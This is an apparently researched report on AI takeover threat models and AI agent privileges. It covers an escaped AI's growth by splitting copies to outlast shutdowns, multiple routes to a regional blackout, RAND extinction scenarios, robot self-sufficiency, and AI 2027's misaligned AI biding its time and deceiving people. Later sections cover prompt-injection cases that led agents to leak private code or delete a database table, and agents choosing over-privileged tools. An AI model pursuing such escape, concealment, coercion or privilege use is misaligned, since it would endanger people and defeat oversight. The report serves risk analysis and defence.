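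Several of the example's assumptions are doubtful. Earnings per copy would probably fall long before the millionth copy, because the copies would compete with each other for work. Computing costs are also changing. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year, though authorised competitors get the same savings. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI expects scarce computing to raise the price of the most capable models while everyday users move to smaller ones. That would raise an escaped AI's costs, but also the price it could charge for its work.

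The assumption of a single shutdown matters most. An AI might split its copies into groups with separate accounts and no links between them. If investigators found and closed a tenth of the groups each month, growth would slow but not stop. At *w*/*c* = 1.5, the number of copies would still multiply by 1.35 each month and reach a million in about 38 months. To stop the operation, investigators would have to find groups faster than the others could replace them, or trace one group from another.

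### Ten routes instead of one

The usual reply to calculations that multiply the probabilities of many steps is that an AI whose business failed might still have other plans. Joe Carlsmith makes such a calculation in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith gives a probability to each of six claims, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies them. The result, first released in 2021, was about a 5 percent chance of existential catastrophe by 2070, which Carlsmith had raised to more than 10 percent by May 2022. The blackout calculation used the same method, multiplying four steps at 50 percent each to get a 6.25 percent chance of success.

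Sotala, in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, emphasises that things could go wrong in several different ways, any one of which could lead to disaster. An AI that wants a blackout might steal an engineer's password, bribe a contractor, or tamper with a supplier's software. If it has ten independent routes and each has a 6.25 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0625)¹⁰ ≈ 48%.

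This doesn't refute Carlsmith's method. The fifth of the six claims is that power-seeking by AI systems grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone. Any route to that outcome would make the claim true, so its probability should already include all the routes. The mistake is to multiply the probabilities of the steps in one particular plan as if the AI had no other.

The 48 percent figure holds only if the routes are independent, and real ones often share a step. Suppose all ten blackout routes end with the same task, keeping operators from restoring power, and the AI gets one try at it with a 50 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one route succeeds is then about 37 percent. If better recovery plans cut the AI's chance at that last step to 5 percent, the total falls to about 4 percent, even though nobody has blocked any of the ten ways in. An operator with a limited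 budget should therefore look for steps many routes share.

A failed attempt can also prevent later ones. If the AI tries its ten routes one after another, and half of its failures lead the operator to find it and shut it down, its chance of success is only about 12 percent. If one failure in ten leads to shutdown, the chance is about 33 percent. Routes can also fail together because the AI isn't capable enough for any of them. If one model in eight could manage half of the routes and the other seven could manage none, each route would still have an average success rate of 6.25 percent, but the chance that at least one of the ten would work would be only 12.5 percent.

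One route to access can also make another easier. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 interview, Shulman describes AIs that attack infrastructure through computer networks, threaten people with biological weapons, build robot armies, hide "seed" copies that people can never eradicate, and offer technology to countries that cooperate. A country that accepted the technology might also host the servers. Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) includes a gradual route, in which people hand more and more of the economy to AI because doing so is profitable. An AI that had gained power this way could later find a faster way to gain more. The access people had granted would then make it easier for the AI to get more for itself, so an operator can't treat the two as separate risks.

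### Objections to the premises

Karnofsky's lone AI must first copy its own model files, which may be very large, to machines its developer doesn't control. Ordinary hacked laptops would be of little use, because the most capable models need data-centre chips with a lot of memory. Evidence that current systems can copy themselves this way is mixed, as the two conflicting studies in the review by Uuk and colleagues showed. Open-weight models don't need to escape, because anybody can download their files. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the best of these were six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. A developer that keeps its files secure therefore delays the problem by about that long, unless open models fall further behind.

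The AIs must also cooperate, which Karnofsky assumes at the outset. Copies of one model would probably have similar aims, and models that different companies trained by similar methods might too. But small differences in aims could matter a great deal once there was power to divide, and an AI might do better by reporting a rival's plot than by joining it. Karnofsky responds to the idea of a balance of power between AIs by arguing that their total strength relative to humans is what matters, but this holds only if most of them take the same side. A lone AI running copies of itself would find cooperation easier, so the slow world is more dangerous in this respect.

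The AI would also have to keep its plans secret for long enough. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but notes that civil wars and revolutions also have warning signs and can still break out quickly. The comparison may be too pessimistic, since a civil war has people on both sides, while an AI takeover would be bad for nearly everybody, so most people would have a reason to unite against it. But people have the same kind of reason to unite against climate change and haven't done so very effectively.

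Finally, the AI would have to turn copies and money into power. Somebody who suddenly had to manage a million new researchers would struggle to find them all useful work. In July 2026 Epoch AI argued that the difficulty of dividing up work and recombining the results might hold back even millions of automated researchers. Building factories and running experiments also takes time. People might change the rules if an AI became too successful. A participant in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion predicted that if an AI came to dominate the stock market, governments would close electronic trading and make people buy shares in person. An AI that stayed small enough to avoid that reaction would have less money to spend.

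### How capable the AI would have to be

Bostrom's claim that existing integration hardly matters depends on an AI outperforming the rest of civilisation in at least one of the six abilities, and probably in several. Karnofsky's scenario of wide deployment requires only human-level ability at remote work, but it also requires millions of copies that share an aim. Neither argument shows that limited access would fail to constrain a single AI of roughly human ability.

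The escaped AI of the slow world needs a narrower set of skills. It has to find security flaws, run its own copies, earn more than it costs and deal with people, but it need not be the best in the world at any of these. It also has to be very reliable. Even in the favourable version of the growth example, it must go more than ten months without a fatal mistake, with nobody to rescue it when an account closes or a server fails. Running a secret business unsupervised for months is much harder than the day-long software tasks that AI agents often finish now, though the length of task they can finish has been growing quickly.

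An AI with aims smaller than world takeover would need fewer resources. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), Sotala calls the ability to cause a catastrophe a "major strategic advantage", which is a lower bar than the ability to take over the world. An AI might kill hundreds of millions of people in a failed takeover attempt. It might also turn against its developers only to gain some independence, perhaps because it expects a more powerful AI to attempt a takeover. An AI that aims to black out one region needs even less. It does not need a headquarters, a profitable business or a million copies if it can break into the right network once and keep the operators out for long enough.

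## Scenario studies of whether AI could do without people

An AI that took over the world would have to maintain the whole system that supports it, whereas one that blacked out a single region could keep running in a data centre elsewhere. Its chips would need electricity, cooling and eventually replacement, and in 2026 all of these still depend on human work. Several scenario studies examine whether AI could do that work instead.

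### RAND's extinction study

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation, a US think tank, tried to disprove their hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that they asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They didn't count the collapse of society as extinction if anyone survived. They examined the threats from nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate).

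They concluded that even if an AI launched all of the roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads in the world, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. There are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

The team found pathogens harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 3,000, it would have to kill all but about one person in 2.7 million. The team thought a combination of pathogens might come close to this, but isolated communities would shut themselves off. The AI would have to find and kill them separately, and it might no longer be running by then. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports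 the team's view that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The team couldn't say whether this scenario was likely, but did not rule it out.

Geoengineering came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, could make the Earth uninhabitable. The team called this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis" but was unsure what part AI would play.

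Vermeer and colleagues drew four requirements from the three scenarios. The AI would have to aim to cause extinction, control the key physical systems, be able to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to keep operating without people. Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any one of the four would fail.

Low integration affects two of these requirements, and it would hinder an AI more in maintaining itself without people than in producing the means to kill them. An AI without control of a laboratory or factory might persuade people to do the work there, which the study considers possible for pathogens. But it couldn't rely on people to keep its servers running after the pathogen had killed them.

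Geoengineering may be an exception, because an AI that had already released enough gas wouldn't need to outlive the people it killed. The Sociable's list of minimum capabilities for this scenario doesn't include surviving without people. But the AI would first need chemical plants to produce the gas on an enormous scale, without their staff or international monitors realising what it was for.

### How much a scenario study can establish

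One workable scenario would refute the team's hypothesis, but failing to find one doesn't confirm it. The Existential Risk Observatory objects in *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that the team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these three threats. The claim that an AI needs all four capabilities has the same weakness, because it is based only on the scenarios the team examined.

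The study's physical limits are better established than its assumptions about behaviour. The number of warheads limits any attacker, however clever, but nobody knows how many people an AI could deceive, or for how long. The study does not estimate the probability of extinction. It is useful in practice because it identifies measures that would help regardless of what access an AI obtained. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance.

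The team also concluded that none of their scenarios could cause extinction by accident. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that an AI catastrophe doesn't require hostile intent, since organisational failures or competition to deploy AI could contribute to one. Both conclusions could be right, because Sienicki and Sienicki count irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as catastrophes alongside extinction, and an accident might cause irreversible collapse without killing everyone.

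### Self-sufficient AI

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, set out the idea of self-sufficient AI in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. AI would be self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died.

At first, the AI systems would only have to keep running, which means repairing power stations, cooling equipment and buildings. They could run more copies on the same hardware by making their software more efficient, but only up to a point. After that, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power supplies. Over longer periods, they would also have to replace resources that ran out and cope with pollution from their own industry.

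Cotra's definition depends on deployment as well as ability. AI might be able to maintain a power grid but unable to save itself if people had always done the physical work and few robots could take over. Cotra expects this gap between ability and deployment to last no more than a couple of years in the AI industry, which is lightly regulated and already automating its own research. If a supplier were slow to automate, an AI company could try to do the supplier's work itself.

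Cotra expects a much shorter delay than Narayanan and Kapoor expect in the wider economy. Her reasons are convincing for AI laboratories and chip designers, but less so for mines and power lines, which self-sufficient AI would also need and which AI companies mostly don't own.

In a later post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages. AI reaches *adequacy* in an industry when removing all the people would no longer cut output to zero. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI would do more harm than removing the people, and *supremacy* when removing the people would increase output. Cotra thinks AI is already close to adequacy in AI research, and that it would reach adequacy later in making chips, power plants and everything else it runs on, once there were enough robots.

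Adequacy alone would not make AI self-sufficient. Suppose that a tenth of all AI chips fail each year and that, without people, AI could replace only a fifth of the failed chips. The stock would shrink by 8 percent a year and halve in a little over eight years. Assuming it could keep the power on, the AI would have to improve its factories in that time.

### The disagreement between Cotra and Lee

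In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate published in Asterisk, Cotra says she thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance of never happening. His median estimate is 50 years. They trace much of this difference to robots.

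Factories already make humanoid robots, but the robots aren't very useful yet. Cotra suspects the main problem is their software, in which case better AI could make existing bodies much more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, which is harder for robots than dancing. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train a robot. Other kinds of sensor might make up for this, as lidar does in self-driving cars.

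Lee is at least as worried about repair. A person can work for decades, while a robot might need to go back to the factory after a week with a worn-out elbow motor. Lee cites Starship as an example of slow progress. Its delivery robots looked ready to spread everywhere six years before the debate, and although the company has grown a lot since then, they are still far from everywhere.

Cotra asks whether we should simply assume that robot production will double every year once the robots' bodies are good enough. If factories made 10,000 robots in the first year and doubled their output annually, they would have made about 10 million after ten years. If nobody could repair the robots, the number still working would depend on how long each one lasts.

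| Working life of a robot | Robots working in the tenth year |
|---|---|
| One week | about 100,000 |
| One year | about 5 million |
| Ten years | about 10 million |

Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, so ten years of doubling could be enough if the robots last. Lee has in mind 100 million to a billion robots, and expects reaching that number to take 10 to 20 years from a good prototype. At the same rate of doubling, factories would pass 100 million robots in the fourteenth year and a billion in the seventeenth. Cotra and Lee therefore disagree partly about how many robots AI would need and partly about when the doubling of useful, durable robots can begin.

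Lee also doubts that companies will want to remove the last human workers, because it is often cheaper to install a fixed, specialised robot and pay a person to bring it parts than to buy a humanoid that can do both jobs. Companies could automate 99 percent of a job this way and still need somebody for the rest. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these leftover tasks, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing around the same time.

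Another obstacle is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that workers have but nobody has written down. Lee suggests that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating chip factories would be profitable, and that more capable AI could work out what was missing by trial and error. Lee isn't sure the profits would be so large, since the most routine work there is probably automated already. Collier's question about less profitable suppliers is harder to answer, because a factory can stop for lack of a cheap part whose production nobody had much reason to automate.

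Cotra and Lee agree that AI could run a society through human workers long before it could do without them. Workers would wear cameras and earpieces, and the AI would tell them exactly what to do, so they wouldn't need expert knowledge. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, although he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. He doubts Cotra's suggestion that a few thousand workers might be enough, because the remaining human tasks are spread all over the world and someone has to be at each site, such as a mine in Chile that supplies something the AI needs.

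### Robots and factories in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how a misaligned AI might overcome its dependence on people. In the scenario, an AI called Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in late 2027, but it waits because people could probably still "pull the plug" and have nuclear weapons and more physical power than it does. It cares more about succeeding than about acting quickly, so it gives good advice, trades favours and lets people become dependent on it.

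In 2028 the US and China, each afraid of the other's weapons, open special economic zones where AI plans the factories and governments waive most regulations. Agent-5 directs the human builders through phones and augmented-reality glasses, much like the earpieces Cotra and Lee discuss. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2030 the AI that has replaced Agent-5 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and uses drones to kill the survivors, which is the follow-up work that RAND's team considered so difficult. The robot economy keeps the servers running.

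The order of events in this scenario matters more than the dates. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that people probably lose their last plausible chance of control in December 2027, before the zones exist and more than two years before the AI kills people on a large scale. The AI still needs human workers for most of that time. In an alternative ending, an oversight committee votes to slow down, cuts off the shared memory through which copies of an earlier AI coordinate, and later shuts that AI down. People's physical advantage is useful there only because they act before the AI has captured the institutions needed to use it.

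The speed of factory building is one of the scenario's more doubtful assumptions. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe it as about five times faster than the conversion of car factories to make planes and tanks in the Second World War. They estimate that a fully autonomous robot economy could double in about a year, partly because a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. But a car factory buys its steel, chips and machine tools, so making its own weight in cars is much easier than making another factory. They acknowledge that all of this is hard to predict, and think much faster doubling might eventually be possible.

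Several of the same forecasters have since brought their forecasts forward. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They relied most on an estimate by METR, from which they calculated that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

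These forecasts are about work done on computers. If they are right, highly capable AI could arrive while the world still has few useful robots, and for a period it would still need people even though it could outthink them. Better AI would also help to design robots and run factories, which could shorten that period.

### Robots that an AI could take over

An AI wouldn't have to build robots if it could seize ones that people had already bought. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), another RAND paper, warns that millions of robots, including humanoids, self-driving cars and drones, could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI or the people using it. In one of their scenarios, hijacked vehicles and drones attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach and block the roads that emergency services would use. Repairs might then be slow because robots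 had replaced many of the people who knew how to do them.

Vermeer and colleagues' main remedy is *least functionality*, a principle from computer security that resembles least privilege. A robot should have only the parts and computing power its job requires. A hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid, and a robot that can't run a large AI model on board is less useful to an AI as a body. They also suggest that robots might accept software updates only while plugged into an authorised charging station. They warn that most such limits have an economic cost, since the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful.

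The size of that cost depends partly on how much automation will rely on general-purpose robots. If Lee is right that specialised machines will usually be cheaper, companies will often choose the safer design anyway. If AI needs general-purpose robots to finish automating the economy, as Cotra expects, restricting them will cost more but will also delay AI's self-sufficiency for longer.

People may also struggle to use their physical advantage in a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised the US president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. According to RAND, the AI in this scenario controls robots, drones, and water and power systems. Participants recommended incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. Many thought that if an AI was responsible,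 an effective response might be nearly impossible because it had already spread so widely. The organisers had written that spread into the scenario, so the exercise doesn't show how likely it is. But it does suggest that people could lose time working out who was attacking them.

### Whether an AI that needs people is safe

An AI that needs people to keep its servers running has a good reason not to kill them all, but much less reason not to rule them. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control while still depending on humans for key physical tasks. The Existential Risk Observatory makes a similar point in its criticism of RAND's extinction study, citing the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and after which the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. An attacker can therefore gain control by killing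 roughly one person in 8,000, and can decide later what to do with the rest.

Germany had an army in the Netherlands, though, and an AI would need a comparable threat or the help of people who could make one. People who kept the power plants running could also refuse to work. But a strike succeeds only if enough of them join, and an AI that controlled communications could make one hard to organise. If the AI stayed in control long enough, it could have people build the robots that would replace them.

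The number of people an AI needs affects how it could get their help. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people currently sustain the world's AI systems. An AI could hardly threaten that many people individually, but it might not have to, because miners and electricians already keep AI running without thinking about it, and many would probably keep working if they were still paid. If automation reduced the number to a few thousand, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough. Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track this number over time.

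Dependence also deters only an AI that wants to survive and understands what it depends on. An AI that wrongly believed it could manage without people might attack them anyway. RAND's findings suggest that such an AI would still struggle to kill everyone. They are much less reassuring about a pandemic that killed a billion people, because an AI could cause one without surviving the collapse or hunting down isolated communities.

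A small AI population might also need less industry than Cotra's definition suggests. Solar panels can work for decades, and a few copies of an AI with their own panels and robots might run on salvaged chips while they slowly rebuilt industry. They would already have to be off the grid, with robots able to repair one another, because the grid could fail within days of losing its staff. This would not work for an AI that depended on large data centres.

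Finally, the AI might not need robots at all. Cotra thinks superintelligent AI could direct laboratory research towards tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, and finds it hard to give this a very low probability. Lee agrees that enough smart AI would probably find some way to replace human physical labor, but thinks it could take decades. If an AI built such machines, it could become self-sufficient while people still staffed nearly every mine and power plant, so counting robots or workers would give little warning.

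## What tools and privileges AI agents have been given

People already connect AI agents to email, databases, code and payment systems, although robots that could replace miners may be decades away. These connections determine how much a misaligned agent could do without breaking into any system. Developers publish much of the software behind these connections, so researchers can count the programs.

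### How an agent gets its reach

A language model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, a developer puts the model inside a program that gives it a list of tools with a description of each. When the model writes a request that names a tool and supplies its inputs, the program runs the tool and returns the result to the model. An agent asked to move a meeting might first request the calendar, read it, and then request the change.

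Developers used to write separate code to connect each AI application to each service. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic released the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), an open standard for these connections. Anthropic's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* compares the standard to a USB-C port. An MCP *server* is a small program that offers one or more tools to any application that supports MCP. Soria Parra (2025), in *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation*, lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that support it. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), downloads of the software kits for building with MCP recently passed 400 million a month, four times as many as at the start of the year.

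Most tools also need a *credential*, such as a password or an access token, to log in to a service. A user may lend the agent their own access, or an administrator may give the agent its own account. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, define an agent's *effective authority* as every operation it can cause on every resource, directly or through a credential or tool server within its reach. This authority can be much broader than a tool's name suggests. For example, a tool server for a database usually logs in with a stored password, which the model can use without seeing, and the database then accepts any command the account permits.

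Some MCP servers require no credential. MCP began as a way to connect tools on a user's own computer, and its first version did not require one. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers on the internet. About 41 percent offered their tools to anyone who connected, 29 percent required a fixed key, and 30 percent used OAuth, a standard that lets users approve access without handing over a password. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one let any agent read more than 5,000 of a company's internal records, including customers' names and addresses, although nobody had decided to grant that access.

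Developers also extend agents with *skills*, which are folders of instructions and scripts. A skill runs with the credentials the agent already holds, so adding one can change what the agent does with its access without giving it any new accounts. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites a count of 238,180 different skills by March 2026.

### What developers publish and install

The broadest count of tools comes from Stein, at the UK AI Security Institute, and covers November 2024 to February 2026. Stein searched the code-sharing site GitHub and a directory of MCP servers called Smithery, then used a language model to discard entries that weren't servers. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

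The language model also sorted the tools by what they do. *Perception* tools read data, *reasoning* tools analyse it or help with planning, and *action* tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Stein separated narrow tools, such as one that sends cryptocurrency, from general-purpose ones, such as one that controls a web browser, and used downloads to estimate use.

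| Measure | Start of period | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Action tools, share of downloads from registered companies' servers | 21% (November 2024) | 71% |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| Servers with payment tools | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| New servers with signs of AI help | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

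Of the 177,436 tools developers have published, half are still for perception, such as reading, and 36 percent are for action, but the action tools get about twice as many downloads. Tools for software and other IT work make up 67 percent of all tools and about 90 percent of server downloads. The shift towards action came largely from tools that operate a browser or a whole computer. These tools are hard to govern one by one because the same browser tool can read the news or, if the user has logged in to a bank, move money.

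To judge how much was at stake, Stein matched the tools to occupations in O\*NET, a US government database. In its survey, workers rate how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation or finances. Most action tools serve occupations in the middle of this scale, such as computer systems administration. Finance is the main exception, with far more tools than expected given its high stakes. A few tools are for managing medication, filing taxes and navigating drones.

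The scale rates the occupation instead of the tool, so it can rate a tool's stakes too high or too low. Stein notes that tools for high-stakes jobs usually do the less critical parts of those jobs, such as processing medical images but not authorising prescriptions. A tool that runs commands on a computer would count as medium-stakes systems administration even if the computer were in a power company's control room.

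The number of payment tools grew about 34-fold in 13 months, roughly in line with the 36-fold growth in all public tools. About 8 percent of servers now have a payment tool. Stein found a trend towards cryptocurrency payments, which are harder to reverse and get less regulatory oversight than bank transfers. A payment tool doesn't provide any money itself, so somebody still has to connect a funded account.

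The growth in AI-built servers matters because, if agents can write their own tools, the supply no longer depends on how many human programmers have time to make them. Stein counted a server as AI-assisted if its first month of development left any clear trace of a coding agent, such as a signature on a change to the code, so some of the rise may reflect coding agents that sign their work automatically. The method also misses a lot of AI help. In a check on 197 code repositories, it flagged only 28 percent of those whose documentation a commercial detector judged to be mostly AI-written. A new tool still needs a credential to reach anything private, and an agent doesn't gain one by writing the tool.

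### How well downloads measure use

Stein had data on how often servers were downloaded, but not on whether agents then called their tools. A developer who sets up ten virtual machines may download the same server ten times and never use it. Stein also had download figures for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, and counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. A popular server with twenty action tools and one reading tool therefore raises the action share, even if agents use it mostly for reading. The sample also leans towards programmers, since IT tools made up about 90 percent of downloads but 80 percent of the uses recorded by Smithery.

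When Stein asked machine learning graduates to classify samples of the tools, they matched the language model's choice between perception, reasoning and action 81 percent of the time. Their *Fleiss' kappa*, a measure of agreement on which 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.7 for that choice but only 0.3 for the choice between narrow and general-purpose. The rise in action tools is therefore better established than the smaller rise in general-purpose ones.

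The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users' calls to MCP tools in August 2026 were 98 times their January level. The foundation, which now hosts MCP, gives no absolute number and doesn't separate calls that only read data from calls that change it. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), a security study from November, covers 90,200 tools, about half of Stein's total, on 10,121 servers. The two studies collected servers in different ways, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the number of tools has fallen.

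### More access than the task needs

The number of tools an agent has is a poor measure of whether it has more access than it should. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant whose user asks for a summary of the open issues, such as bug reports, in one GitHub repository. The task needs two read-only tools on that repository. But if the user logs in with a common type of access token, the agent gets about 40 tools that work on all of the user's repositories, including 16 tools that can make changes.

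Suppose the user has access to 50 repositories, 48 of them private, as in Parkinson and colleagues' worked example. The agent then has roughly

40 × 50 = 2,000 combinations of tool and repository,

and 16 × 50 = 800 of them can change something. The task needs two. The excess is a risk even if the agent has no aims of its own, because somebody can hide instructions in a public issue. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report of such an attack, in which the hidden text led an agent to copy its user's private code and publish it.

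A token limited to reading one repository would have stopped this. But the user's next task might be fixing a failed build, which requires write access, and the one after that might involve a different repository. The user would have to keep extending a narrow token, and most people readily approve requests for more access. Parkinson and colleagues propose that agents borrow extra access for a few minutes at a time from a limited budget, with more powerful access using up more of it. Part of this is already possible, since GitHub can issue tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories.

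Excessive permissions existed long before AI agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study in which 99.8 percent of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed, and a vendor's finding that accounts on cloud services used only 1 percent of their permissions. An ordinary workflow follows a fixed script, so it won't use its extra permissions unless somebody tampers with it, but an agent chooses its own steps and may well try them.

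*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), the first large measurement of MCP software, scanned 2,562 applications and found that 1,438 used network functions and 1,237 used system functions, such as starting other programs. It did not establish whether the applications needed these functions, as a weather tool needs the network, so the counts don't show how much access was excessive. They are more useful as a measure of what a compromised tool could reach. Li and colleagues point out that MCP servers often run directly on a user's computer, without the permission checks that phones apply to apps.

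*MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, November 2026) more directly compares the access that setup instructions call for with the operations in the code, using 254 public servers that connect agents to databases. For 207 of them (81.5 percent), the instructions call for a higher level of access than the code uses. For example, one server's instructions recommend an account with complete control of the database, although its code only reads three tables of background information. The instructions for 47 servers call for this kind of control, and 31 of those servers only read and add records.

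These figures describe the access that the instructions recommend, and live systems may differ. A careful administrator can ignore the instructions and create an account with fewer privileges. Some servers may also run commands that don't appear in their code, and so need more access than Ma and colleagues could detect. But an administrator in a hurry will probably follow the instructions.

In a demonstration, Ma and colleagues also set up a server that was meant only to produce reports but logged in with an administrator's credential. When they fed the agent misleading text, it chose an administrative command, and the database deleted a table of users' names and email addresses. The agent didn't have to steal a password or exploit a flaw. If a grid operator used such a server, its inventory might list a reporting tool without showing that the tool could delete the records it reported on.

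Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported a much lower figure for skills in *SkillScope*. They looked for suspicious steps in 68,312 public skills, then ran sample tasks to check whether the user's request covered each step and whether the task still worked without it. They confirmed excess steps in 6,590 skills, just under 10 percent. One skill was supposed to chart the user's work sessions, but it also sent the report to an outside Telegram account and collected the user's command history.

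The two results are compatible because Wu and colleagues counted things that skills do, while Ma and colleagues counted access that servers request and may never use. The lower figure is probably the better guide to everyday harm from an ordinary agent. Unused access matters more if the agent is misaligned, because it could start using that access at any time.

### Whether agents choose the more powerful tool

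In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use privileges they don't need. They gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with six tools that could do the job, three of which had more privilege than necessary. Six models used an over-privileged tool in more than 30 percent of tasks. The best three, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5, did so in less than 10 percent.

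Minor failures made agents more likely to use more powerful tools. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in 5 tasks, and in 35 others after trying two ordinary tools and getting temporary errors, such as a lost connection. Several models had some of their highest rates in infrastructure tasks, where an engineer might also use administrator rights when something breaks. An agent without misaligned aims could make the same choices just to finish the job. Leading models have improved since the test, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

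*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports an easy but partial remedy. On the same 544 tasks, telling the agent each tool's privilege and cost reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant details in the same format did not. This supports part of Parkinson and colleagues' proposal, which relies on agents taking notice of such costs. But the labels work only if the agent cooperates, whereas restricting the credential works whatever the agent's aims are. Parkinson and colleagues also warn that visible costs could show a hijacked agent which resources are sensitive, and a misaligned agent could use the labels in the same way.

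### Access inside organisations

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), the latest edition of a survey that began in 2024, examines products instead of tools. It covers 30 widely used agents, using public information and correspondence with their developers. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of the 30 have their own formal safety and evaluation documents, though developers share much more about what their agents can do.

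According to the AI Agent Index website, sites can't verify or control agents' access, and only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically. Unusual AI activity may therefore not stand out even where AI is rare, because a company can hardly raise an alarm about an AI login if it can't distinguish the AI from a customer.

An index of products can't show what a particular customer has connected, and public counts of tools miss most of what organisations build for themselves. Some of this software is deliberately kept private. In July 2026 Anthropic was testing a way to connect Claude to servers inside a company's private network without exposing them to the internet, so searches like Zhou and colleagues' could not find them. It had also introduced a feature that lets an administrator authorise a tool once for a whole organisation, and employees then get access through their existing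 work accounts. This makes central control easier, but a single mistake could give thousands of people's agents the same excess access.

Organisations may not know what their agents can access. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that software accounts far outnumber people's accounts. Software accounts often have permanent permissions that nobody reviews, and some remain after the project that needed them has ended. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) adds that one agent may hold credentials for customer records, email, cloud computing and payments at once. Such an agent could gain access to more systems, for example by finding a password in an email and using it elsewhere. Neither work estimates how many agents have access this broad.

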